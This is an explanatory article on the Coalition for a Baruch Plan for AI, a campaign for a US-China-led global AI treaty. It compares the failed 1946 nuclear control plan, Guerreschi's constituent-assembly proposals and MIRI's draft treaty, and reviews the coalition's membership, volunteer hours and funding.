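# The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI and its campaign for a global treaty

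## The 1946 plan for nuclear control and its use as a model for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (CBPAI) is a small alliance of non-governmental organisations that the activist and entrepreneur Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024. It campaigns for a binding global treaty on artificial intelligence, led by the United States and China. Guerreschi says the treaty would have to prevent superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field) and grave misuse of AI, and reduce the global concentration of power and wealth.

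The coalition takes its name from a proposal that the United States made to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb. Under the proposal, an international authority would take charge of nuclear materials and plants everywhere, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The proposal failed, and its value as a model for AI depends a good deal on why it failed.

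### What the United States proposed

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, announced a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson to work out an American policy on atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The board's best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. The committee and the board's joint work, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in late March.

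The consultants started from the problem that most of the steps that lead to a nuclear power station also lead to a bomb, so an inspector who visits a national enrichment plant has to guess what its owners intend. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes their solution, which was to take the dangerous plants away from states. Any national attempt to build one would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would have much less to look for.

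A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would hold these powers:

- **Ownership.** It would own and run uranium and thorium mines, refineries and all plants making material fit for bombs. It would also do its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff could recognise new dangers.
- **Licensing.** States and companies could keep "safe" activities under licence, such as research reactors and power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought they could adulterate so that it would not readily explode.
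- **Inspection.** It would check the licensed sites, survey the world's ores and look into suspected secret plants.

The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. The consultants estimated that a state that did seize them would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. The other members could use that year to respond, by war if necessary. Lilienthal acknowledged that this was only a warning system. It also relied partly on denaturing, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes was highly speculative at the time and has not worked out since.

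President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch thought a warning system was too weak. He estimated that it would give three months to a year of warning, expected technical progress to shorten that time, and insisted on "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Security Council would decide on the punishment, and none of its five permanent members could use its veto (the power of one state to block a decision that the others support) to protect an offender. This was a sharp change from a year earlier, when the United States had wanted the veto in the UN Charter so that other countries could not order American forces into action. After mining executives lobbied him, Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over mines from ownership to a vaguer "dominion".

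The most contentious part was the order of events. The system would come into force in stages, starting with a survey of raw materials and dealing with the American bombs last. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and destroy its stock once effective controls existed, but his delegation never said at which stage that would be. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little.

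### Why it failed

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 to the opening session of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-member body that the General Assembly had created that January. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament before verification. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and committees would work out the checks afterwards. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the Gromyko Plan would have required it to disarm before anyone could verify what the Soviet Union was doing.

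Gromyko's objections to the American plan went well beyond the veto. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a state's internal affairs, and he said the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. Moscow later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but not resident inspectors, and it proposed almost nothing on secret plants. It also had reason to distrust a UN control body, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any such body to be American in practice.

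The votes below come from Wu and, for June 1948, from the U.S. State Department.

| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission, first report (largely the US plan) | 10 | 0 | 2 (Soviet Union, Poland) |
| September 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission, second report | 10 | 1 (Soviet Union) | 1 (Poland) |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council, US resolution approving the reports | 9 | 2 (Soviet Union, Ukraine) | 0 |
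| 22 June 1948 | Security Council, Canadian resolution passing the reports to the General Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 (Soviet Union, Ukraine) |
| Autumn 1948 | General Assembly, the majority plan (non-binding) | 40 | 6 | 4 |

The third vote, in June 1948, was the formal veto. Accounts often date it eighteen months too early, and even Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December 1946 vote in the Security Council. The Commission had already reported a deadlock by June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

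Wu suggests that diplomats may have missed a chance to save the plan in 1947, when the Soviets proposed an amendment that would have let the Authority make some decisions by majority vote. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, because they think several causes were each probably sufficient to make the plan fail. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb project, was telling officials that the Soviets needed about twenty years to build a bomb, which made the American monopoly look worth keeping. Secrecy made American policy worse, and one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

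No redrafting could have solved the underlying problem with inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government saw that as a threat to its survival.

Zaidi and Dafoe's most relevant finding for anyone hoping to repeat the exercise is that radical schemes can win broad political support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Truman lost interest by mid-1946, and from then on the American and Soviet governments negotiated largely for propaganda. Baruch supported international control only on American terms. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes his view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Zaidi and Dafoe still think the support of hard-headed politicians may be crucial, because they hold the power,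 but it rarely survives the first serious demand for a concession.

Zaidi and Dafoe also give little weight to the dispute over the veto, which puts them at odds with the coalition. Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, blames the veto for the plan's failure and proposes avoiding it through a constituent assembly, a body of delegates convened to write a founding charter. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw in 1946 that the rule hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's procedures. A different voting rule would not have made Stalin want the bomb less or the Americans more willing to give up theirs. A single case is limited evidence, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Soviet side is thinly researched, but the coalition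 still has to show that procedure was the obstacle.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case because it resembles AI in some ways, though they list more differences than similarities. Influential people in 1945 saw both great promise and possible catastrophe in nuclear technology, the science was moving quickly, and rival states were competing for it.

The planners of 1946 believed that good uranium ore was rare, and that control of the mines would therefore give control of the weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which is hard to make. By Guerreschi's figure for 2024, 80 to 90 per cent of advanced chips are made in Taiwan. An authority could plausibly count chips, because they are physical objects. Code and skills would be much harder to track, since anyone who obtains a finished model can easily copy it, and engineers take their knowledge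 with them when they change jobs. Guerreschi accepts that the spread of dangerous AI will probably be much harder to prevent than the spread of nuclear weapons.

Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium ore had proved more abundant than anyone had believed, and control of the mines was no longer workable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects the nuclear industry but does not own it. An AI treaty that relied on controlling chips would run a similar risk if developers learned to get the same results from fewer or more ordinary chips.

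An AI treaty would also require more concessions from private businesses than the nuclear plan. Governments controlled and funded nuclear work in the 1940s, and its commercial value was still unclear, whereas private companies build most AI and businesses across the world already depend on it. The military incentives differ too. Once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, which makes it difficult to agree on how much is enough.

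Finally, the 1946 plan came after the world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the worst harms that people fear from AI are forecasts, some of which depend on contested theory. Guerreschi answers that the plan owed less to Hiroshima than to scientists who foresaw much worse weapons, which is only partly right. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control in 1944, a year before the bombings, but he made little impression on Roosevelt. Serious work on proposals gathered pace only after August 1945, when the public and politicians had just lived through a world war.

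Some differences between 1946 and today favor a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and have less directly opposed interests. They also suggested that the two sides would have found a bargain more easily in 1946 had they been equally armed. The United States and China both have advanced AI industries, so they are closer to equal than the United States and the Soviet Union were when only one had the bomb. But Guerreschi described US-China relations in 2024 as increasingly dominated by confrontation and mistrust, which is a reason not to give these differences too much weight.

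### The coalition's version of the history

Four of the coalition's claims about 1946 can stand comparison with the record, with mixed results.

In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Guerreschi writes that Truman proposed the plan to the UN on the day Donald Trump was born, a coincidence that the coalition uses in its later appeal to Trump. The date is correct. Baruch gave the speech, but Truman had approved its contents, so the claim is reasonable shorthand.

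In the 2024 keynote, Guerreschi goes further and says that the plan would have amounted to "nothing less than a federal and democratic world government". The Authority would have had powers that no international body had held before, including inspectors with free access to every member's territory. But those powers covered only one industry, and the American delegation stressed that the limit on the veto applied to atomic energy alone. Baruch wanted to propose general disarmament, but Byrnes refused. Citizens would not have elected anyone, and the states on the Security Council would have voted on punishments.

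The keynote's account of the plan's failure is wrong, or at best badly phrased. Guerreschi says that the plan "failed to pass the veto of each of the 5 UN veto-holding members", but only the Soviet Union vetoed it. The official record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) shows that, of the eleven states present, only the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against the American resolution. The other four permanent members (the United States, Britain, France and China) all supported it. A plan blocked by one determined rival calls for a different remedy from one that every great power rejects.

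Guerreschi also says that by 1951 both countries were making bombs 3,000 times as destructive as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Neither had tested a hydrogen bomb by then; Zaidi and Dafoe date the first tests to November 1952 for the United States and November 1955 for the Soviet Union. The Hiroshima bomb yielded roughly 15 kilotons, so a bomb 3,000 times as powerful would yield about 45 megatons. The only test on that scale was a Soviet one in 1961. The error matters because Guerreschi uses the figure in the keynote to argue that AI is advancing as fast as nuclear weapons did in their first six years.

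### Who else has invoked the plan

The coalition did not invent the comparison. In its forum appeal, it names five prominent people who, it says, have independently "called for or endorsed" the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, and states that none of them is a member. The details it gives are weaker than that wording suggests. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, reportedly called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in a July 2024 podcast, which falls short of an endorsement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested it, according to a May 2023 *Economist* report, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested it in a December 2023 podcast. The only evidence given here for these three is the coalition's summary.

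The coalition says only that Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "referenced" the model, without giving a date or venue for either. Bostrom referred to the plan at least as early as his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book uses it as a historical example in an argument about whether a power with a commanding lead in AI would use that lead to bring the world under a single order, not to call for a treaty.

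## The first treaty proposal, 2023 to June 2024: an assembly begun by smaller states

Before the coalition existed, Guerreschi tried to start an AI treaty without waiting for the United States or China. He planned for a few smaller states to begin the work and for the great powers to join later. He ran the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative through the Trustless Computing Association, a Swiss non-profit that had until then worked mainly on secure digital communications. The initiative's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) dates the launch to March 2023.

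The idea was much older. In *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, Guerreschi (2007) asked a congress of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for democratic world government, to back a caucus of perhaps 30 states in the UN General Assembly. The caucus would write election rules for a world constituent assembly, and each state's citizens would vote on joining. The AI version cut the number of founding states to about seven and limited the subject to AI and digital communications.

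### How the assembly would work

The procedure had four steps:

1. About seven states from different parts of the world agree on a mandate for the assembly and on the rules for electing it.
2. They invite all other states, until they have a "critical mass".
3. The assembly meets in Geneva for about two months and drafts a charter for a new international organisation.
4. The participating states vote on ratifying the charter at home, and it takes effect once 65 per cent of them have done so.

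The 65 per cent rule comes from a March 2024 article by Guerreschi and Savio, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...*. The proposals varied on the majority needed inside the assembly. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) proposed a supermajority, meaning some share well above half, while later texts pointed to the simple majority that Guerreschi believes the American founders used. The 2023 letter also proposed that states agree on the new organisation's scope and approximate budget before the assembly met, so that they would know roughly what they were committing to.

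With seven participants, the 65 per cent rule would require five states to ratify, so three refusals would block the charter. With thirteen, it would require nine, the same number that the US Constitution required.

Five small founders could therefore bring a charter into force over the objections of two large ones, but they could not bind those two. In 1788 the US Constitution took effect only among the states that had ratified it, and modern treaty law also requires each state's consent. Guerreschi and Savio call the charter "binding" at 65 per cent but don't say which states it would bind. The rule most likely means that no single state can stop the others from going ahead, but any state can still stay out.

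The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed weighting votes in the assembly mainly by population and GDP, because states differ so much in power and because more than three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. Members would commit to near-universal literacy and internet access by a set date, and the weight of GDP would fall to zero over the same period.

The proposal gives no formula, but a rough calculation shows why the United States might object. Suppose every state joined and population and GDP counted equally at first. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and 26 per cent of its output, so it would start with about 15 per cent of the vote and end with 4 per cent. China's share would stay at about 17 per cent throughout.

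Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* traces weighted voting to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, among others, and notes that developing countries pushed against it in the 1960s and 1970s. The initiative approached developing countries first.

Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, under the same rules in every participating state, and another 5 per cent would be chosen at random. Governments would presumably appoint the remaining 75 per cent. Uniform election rules would be awkward for China, which holds no competitive national elections.

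The United States and China could apply at any time, but the initiative would suspend the membership of whichever joined first until the other joined too. This was meant to keep the organisation from becoming one side's alliance. *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (Guerreschi, 2023) included this condition, and it was still in the plan in June 2024. The March 2024 article omits it and provides only for both powers to join on equal terms, or with "moderately higher" voting power.

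### The three agencies

The charter would create one organisation with three agencies. The first, an AI Safety Agency, would set safety standards and enforce a worldwide ban on developing, training, deploying or researching dangerous AI. The organisation would have to decide what counts as dangerous. In its *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs..."* (2024), the initiative accepts that any definition of "safe AGI" (AI of roughly human ability across all tasks) would be arbitrary. Nobody can prove perfect safety, so the organisation would have to choose how much risk of catastrophe to allow. According to the letter to OpenAI, the intelligence services of members and non-members would help with enforcement, but the letter gave no reason why a non-member's services would do so.

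An IT Security Agency would develop and certify secure systems for diplomatic communications and for the controls on advanced AI. The October 2023 plan assigned this job to the Trustless Computing Certification Body, which Guerreschi's association had launched in 2021. The treaty would have turned one of the association's projects into an intergovernmental agency.

Most of the money would go to the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, a joint venture of states and AI companies that would try to build the most capable AI that people could still control. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* (2024) proposes funding the lab mainly through project finance, in which investors are repaid from the project's income. Pension funds and state investment funds would provide the capital, some of it in exchange for non-voting shares, and member states would sign advance contracts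 to buy the lab's products. Companies that contributed staff and intellectual property would get a share of revenue and permanent access to the lab's technology. The first seven states and the first seven companies would also get temporary economic and voting privileges.

The cost estimate was $10-20 billion in November 2023 and at least $15 billion in spring 2024. Around the turn of 2025, Guerreschi put it at "several hundred billion dollars" in a funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. The initiative had warned that the lab's budget would need to grow five to ten times a year to keep up with competitors, which would turn $15 billion into $75-150 billion after one year and at least $375 billion after two. By the initiative's figures, the first four states it consulted had sovereign wealth funds worth $130 billion in total, which might have covered a good part of the early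 estimates but not the later one.

The lab is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's later demand that a treaty prevent superintelligence. Under the heading "Tackling the Superintelligence Option", the initiative said that the new organisation might one day relax its safeguards against loss of control, or deliberately release a superintelligence, if it judged this best for humanity or feared that someone else would release a worse one. In the June 2024 article *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi said the lab would have a "sizeable research program on safe and beneficial superintelligence" and judged the chance of humans keeping control of such a system to be "exceedingly low".

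### The American precedent

The initiative modeled its procedure on the making of the US Constitution, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a "platonic ideal" for AI governance in March 2023. According to Guerreschi, two states invited three others to a convention at Annapolis in 1786, which led to the Constitutional Convention of 1787. That convention approved a text by simple majority. Nine states ratified it at first, and eventually all thirteen did.

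Some of the details are wrong. Virginia invited all the states to Annapolis, and only five took part. The state delegations still present at the end of the 1787 convention approved the text unanimously. But the precedent supports Guerreschi on one point. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had joined the states since 1781, any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen. The convention avoided this requirement by writing a new document that nine states could put into effect.

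Those states had much more in common than seven countries chosen for their diversity would have. They already belonged to a confederation with a common Congress, had just fought a war together, and shared its debts. They were repairing a union they had found too weak, whereas the AI assembly would have to create one.

The strongest American states were also involved from the start. Virginia, the most populous, supplied the plan from which the convention worked. Virginia and New York were still undecided when the ninth state ratified in June 1788, but both ratified within about five weeks. Rhode Island, the smallest state, was the last to ratify, in 1790, after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade. Seven smaller countries could put no such pressure on the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are. If those two countries stayed out, the ban would not cover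 the companies most likely to build what it prohibited.

### Guerreschi's replies

Guerreschi accepts that the ban would need nearly all the powerful states, but argued in the June 2024 keynote that their approval should be the goal of the process and not its starting point, because a process that first needed every great power's permission would never start. Guerreschi (2024), in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, adds that the UN Security Council has lost authority since 1946, which makes it easier to start the process elsewhere.

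This reasonably answers the charge that the plan ignored the great powers. A finished text with dozens of members behind it might be harder to dismiss than an idea. But the United States and China would still have to accept limits on their own AI programmes, in a charter that others had drafted. The initiative's reasons for expecting them to agree were fairly weak. It cited a survey in which 77 per cent of US voters supported a strong AI treaty, and asked how the United States could oppose the process that had produced its own constitution.

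Guerreschi's second reply is that states would gain from joining early even if the great powers stayed away. Members would share the lab's technology and income and could bargain with the superpowers as a group. *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* (Guerreschi, 2024) borrows an idea from a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Members would hold enough essential parts of the chip supply chain that the superpowers needed them too, instead of trying to make everything themselves. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea all have such assets. The four states the initiative consulted in March 2024 were in Africa and South America and could not have supplied that leverage. Without it, the lab would have needed chips that the United States could refuse to sell.

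Finally, Guerreschi points to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In Guerreschi's account, the World Federalist Movement and Trinidad and Tobago started a coalition that grew to 1,600 NGOs and led to a treaty with 124 member states. The case shows that small states and campaigners can create a serious international institution, but also that this approach has limits, because the United States, China and Russia never joined. The court can still do useful work among its members, but a ban on dangerous AI protects nobody if the leading developers are outside it.

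### What happened when states were asked

The first events were due in March 2024, and the founding states were supposed to agree on election rules by the end of that year. In March the initiative met the UN missions of four states in Geneva, including three ambassadors, and was in contact with three more. That spring, Guerreschi wrote in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* that the initiative was close to gathering five to seven states.

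About two weeks later, in April, the initiative published *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*. It said that seven states and three of the top five US AI companies had shown some interest, but that only one small state, which it did not name, had been willing to take part. It postponed the summit planned for 12-13 June in Geneva, asking "how can you have a summit without states?" The post also says that Guerreschi was the only full-time worker and was unpaid, which limited how much diplomacy the initiative could do and partly explains the failure.

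The result still counts against the theory behind the project. The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), published on 23 April, said that what was missing was "not political will but rather a better treaty-making process". The initiative had just offered that process to seven governments, and six would not come to a meeting about it. When the call closed on 1 July, 40 individuals had signed it, including Guerreschi.

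A two-hour "pre-summit" went ahead on 12 June. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024) records that it was hybrid, held partly at a farm estate in Manduria, southern Italy, alongside that year's G7 summit. The programme included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, and a political scientist from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The only serving ambassador listed was Muhammadou Kah of The Gambia, who was also on the association's advisory board. The event was a discussion among experts, and no state agreed to anything.

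The Geneva summit probably never took place. The initiative moved it to November 2024 and then, in the funding application, to spring 2025. In the Effective Altruism Forum appeal, Guerreschi later listed a tour of the United States in October 2025 among the coalition's achievements, but not a Geneva summit.

### An alternative that starts with Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a fifteen-article draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the United States and China, the two countries Guerreschi had left until later.

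| | Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | About seven diverse states; the United States and China join later, together | The United States and China; other states join later |
| How members decide | Weighted votes, by majority or supermajority | Unanimity on a council that begins with the two powers |
| What is restricted | "Dangerous AI", which the new organisation would define | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
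| How members check compliance | A safety agency working with intelligence services, using specially certified IT | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence |
| Joint AI lab | Yes, as a main reason to join | No; a monitored joint project might be one condition for ending the halt |

MIRI's restrictions are far more specific. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers could not carry out any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would need approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some models had already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site.

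A limit on computing would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could do what once took 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore also bans some research, though research is harder to check than chips. MIRI would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which would be easier because perhaps only tens of thousands of people, at most, have the necessary skills.

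The unanimity rule gives each of the two leading powers the veto that Guerreschi wanted to abolish. Scher and colleagues defend the rule as realistic, because no agreement would work unless both countries joined and a small council can change the rules quickly. Other states that refused to cooperate would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

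Guerreschi had already objected to this kind of arrangement in January 2025. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) still favoured an assembly, now with more power for the United States and China, and argued that other states would refuse to obey such strict bans unless they had helped to write them. Scher and colleagues expect most states to sign once they understand the danger, and think that the two powers could pressure the rest. They and Guerreschi disagree about whether it is harder to get the United States and China to agree or to get everyone else to comply afterwards. The initiative's experience in Geneva does not settle this, because the smaller states never drafted anything, and MIRI has not shown that the United States and China can be brought to agree either. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough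 about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

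## The coalition's founding, members and money, from July 2024

Guerreschi turned to NGOs after finding only one state willing to take part in a summit. In late June 2024, Guerreschi wrote in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* that the Trustless Computing Association was building a coalition "initially of NGOs and experts", which states would join later. The article also suggested that the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, could follow Oppenheimer's example and write an "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI" with political scientists. Instead, volunteers prepared the coalition's founding document, a 90-page case that lacked the authority the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report drew from the people who had built the bomb.

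Guerreschi formally announced the coalition in July in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, calling it the "new primary vehicle" for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's aims and methods. The coalition therefore kept the plan for an assembly and a new global organisation, and changed only whom to recruit first.

The coalition's own texts give different dates for its founding. The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* dates the launch to 1 July 2024, and Guerreschi's Effective Altruism Forum appeal gives July 2024. In an early funding application, Guerreschi wrote that the coalition was announced in September 2024 and launched on "December 18th, 2025". That year must be a mistake, because the same application calls Trump the president-elect, which he was only until 20 January 2025. A post of 30 January 2025 confirms that the launch was in December 2024. Most likely,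 the association convened the coalition in July 2024, spent the autumn recruiting, and launched it publicly on 18 December 2024. The September date appears only in the application and may refer to a wider announcement.

The coalition is now its own legal entity, an Italian non-profit with the status of *ente del Terzo settore*, which Italy gives to registered charities and similar bodies. An American organisation, Anti Entropy, is its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it accepts donations for the coalition under its own US charitable status.

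### Who belongs

There were six founding partners, counting the association itself. The table gives the association's descriptions of them and the hours Guerreschi credited to their leaders in the early funding application, around the turn of 2025.

| Founding partner | Leader or representative | Volunteer hours | Standing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustless Computing Association | Rufo Guerreschi | 750 | Convenor |
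| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | 130 | Active campaign group |
| International Congress for the Governance of AI | Wendell Wallach | 80 | Dormant, not yet an NGO |
| World Federalist Movement | Robert Whitfield | 60 | NGO dating from 1947 |
| AITreaty.org | Tolga Bilge | 60 | Open letter and draft treaty, not yet an NGO |
| European Center for Peace and Development | Negoslav Ostojić | Not named | Educational body linked to the UN's University for Peace |

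Two of the six were therefore not yet NGOs, and one of those two had been inactive since 2021. Its leader, Wallach, also sat on the association's board. By the time of the application, Guerreschi said the coalition had grown from six NGOs to ten. It still had ten in December 2026, so recruitment of organisations seems to have stalled after the first few months. In its announcement, the coalition had promised to include states as well as NGOs, but its later member counts include no states.

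In the forum appeal of early 2026, Guerreschi names five of the ten members, all of them founding partners, and still counts AITreaty.org and the dormant congress as NGOs. In 2024 the association listed the World Federalist Movement as a partner, but the appeal lists only the movement's Transnational Working Group on AI, which Whitfield chairs. The working group's support is weaker evidence of backing than a decision by the whole movement would be. Guerreschi often cites the movement's experience with the International Criminal Court.

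PauseAI has confirmed that it joined the coalition. In *CBPAI*, a notice to its volunteers, PauseAI describes the coalition as a new initiative to set up a treaty and an international organisation, and asks for help with a website and social media accounts that barely existed yet. This shows that PauseAI took part at the start, but not how active it has been since. The evidence that the other members joined comes from the coalition's own lists.

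The association also described PauseAI's proposal for a global organisation as "100% aligned" with its own. This is hard to accept, because PauseAI campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, while the initiative wanted a public lab that would compete to build very capable AI and do some research on superintelligence. The two groups could both support a treaty and a strong international body but still disagree about what that body should build.

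Advisers are separate from members and join as individuals. Guerreschi describes more than 40 of them as coming "from the NSA, World Economic Forum, UN, Princeton, Carnegie Council, and McKinsey". The same appeal lists a former chief cryptologist of the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), a former chief economist of the World Economic Forum and an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton. Others held posts at the time, such as the chair of a UN commission on science and technology. The advisers do not speak for these institutions, and the coalition does not claim any of the institutions as members.

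In early 2026 Guerreschi reported "100+ members, advisors, and supporters", a figure that includes both active advisers and people who had only expressed support. The association also lists 20 research partners, including the German AI research centre DFKI and the city of Barcelona, but they joined its computer security projects in 2015 and 2016, before the coalition existed.

### How much rests on one person

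The early application lists the 13 people who had given at least 20 hours. Their hours total 1,815, somewhat more than the "over 1,500" Guerreschi claimed in the same text. Guerreschi gave 750 of them, or 41 per cent. An unnamed volunteer gave 300 and Felix De Simone gave 220, so these three people gave 70 per cent of the hours. The leaders of the other founding partners gave 330 hours between them, or 18 per cent. Guerreschi also gave $3,000 of the $4,200 in cash that volunteers had contributed.

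These are the coalition's own figures, and they cover only its first months. Guerreschi's later totals for volunteer hours are harder to interpret: more than 1,500 again around January 2026, more than 2,100 a few weeks later, and "some 2,000" in the text current in December 2026. Either volunteers did much less after the launch than before it, or nobody was keeping a running count.

### The position in January 2025

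Guerreschi introduced the coalition on 30 January 2025 in a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post said that the coalition could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, "even in the best case scenario". Guerreschi's reasons were that other states would not obey strict bans they had no part in writing, and that outsiders could not judge whether the two governments were making progress until they published a finished treaty, "as it happened for the Baruch Plan".

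The comparison with 1946 is only partly right. The deadlock in the UN Atomic Energy Commission was publicly known, but outsiders could not easily see how much of the talks had become propaganda.

Guerreschi's alternative was still a constituent assembly modelled on the American convention of 1787, but with a concession to "geopolitical realism". China, the United States and other powerful states would have more say in drafting the treaty and receive more of the power and wealth from AI. The initiative had planned to phase out the extra votes for wealth, but the January post doesn't mention a phase-out.

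This concession might have made the assembly easier for the superpowers to accept, but it weakened the case for having one. Smaller states were supposed to comply because they had helped to write the rules, and giving the superpowers more weight would reduce smaller states' influence over those rules. The concession also fits poorly with the post's complaint about "an immense AI-driven concentration of power and wealth". Guerreschi gave no formula for the weights, so the size of the shift is unknown. The post invited criticism and alternatives, but nobody commented.

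The coalition was already trying both to recruit a critical mass of smaller states and to approach Xi, Trump, their advisers and their security agencies, as the early application had proposed. By the end of 2025 it had put most of its effort into Trump's circle.

### The money it has received

The early application on Manifund, a website where people seek charitable funding for projects, raised nothing. The coalition has since reported three awards.

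| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 |
| October 2025 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $10,000 |
| About June 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, award notified | $45,000 |

Guerreschi gives total funding as $70,000 on the Manifund page as it stood on 1 December 2026. This covers only the first two awards, although the third, of $45,000, appears in an update further down the page. If the fund has paid the third award, the total is $115,000. The coalition may have left that award out because the money had not arrived, or it may have used an old figure.

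Kidd, who has helped lead the AI safety training programme MATS, promised in October 2025 to explain the grant the next day. About a year later Guerreschi was still asking for the explanation, and said it would be "the most useful thing on this page". An independent assessment would be valuable because nearly everything known about the coalition's work comes from the coalition itself.

### What the fund's records show

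The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications and organises their evaluation, while wealthy donors provide the money. The November 2026 version of its published grant list has no entry for the coalition or the Trustless Computing Association in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 rounds. Anti Entropy appears in the 2026 round only as the recipient for a different project.

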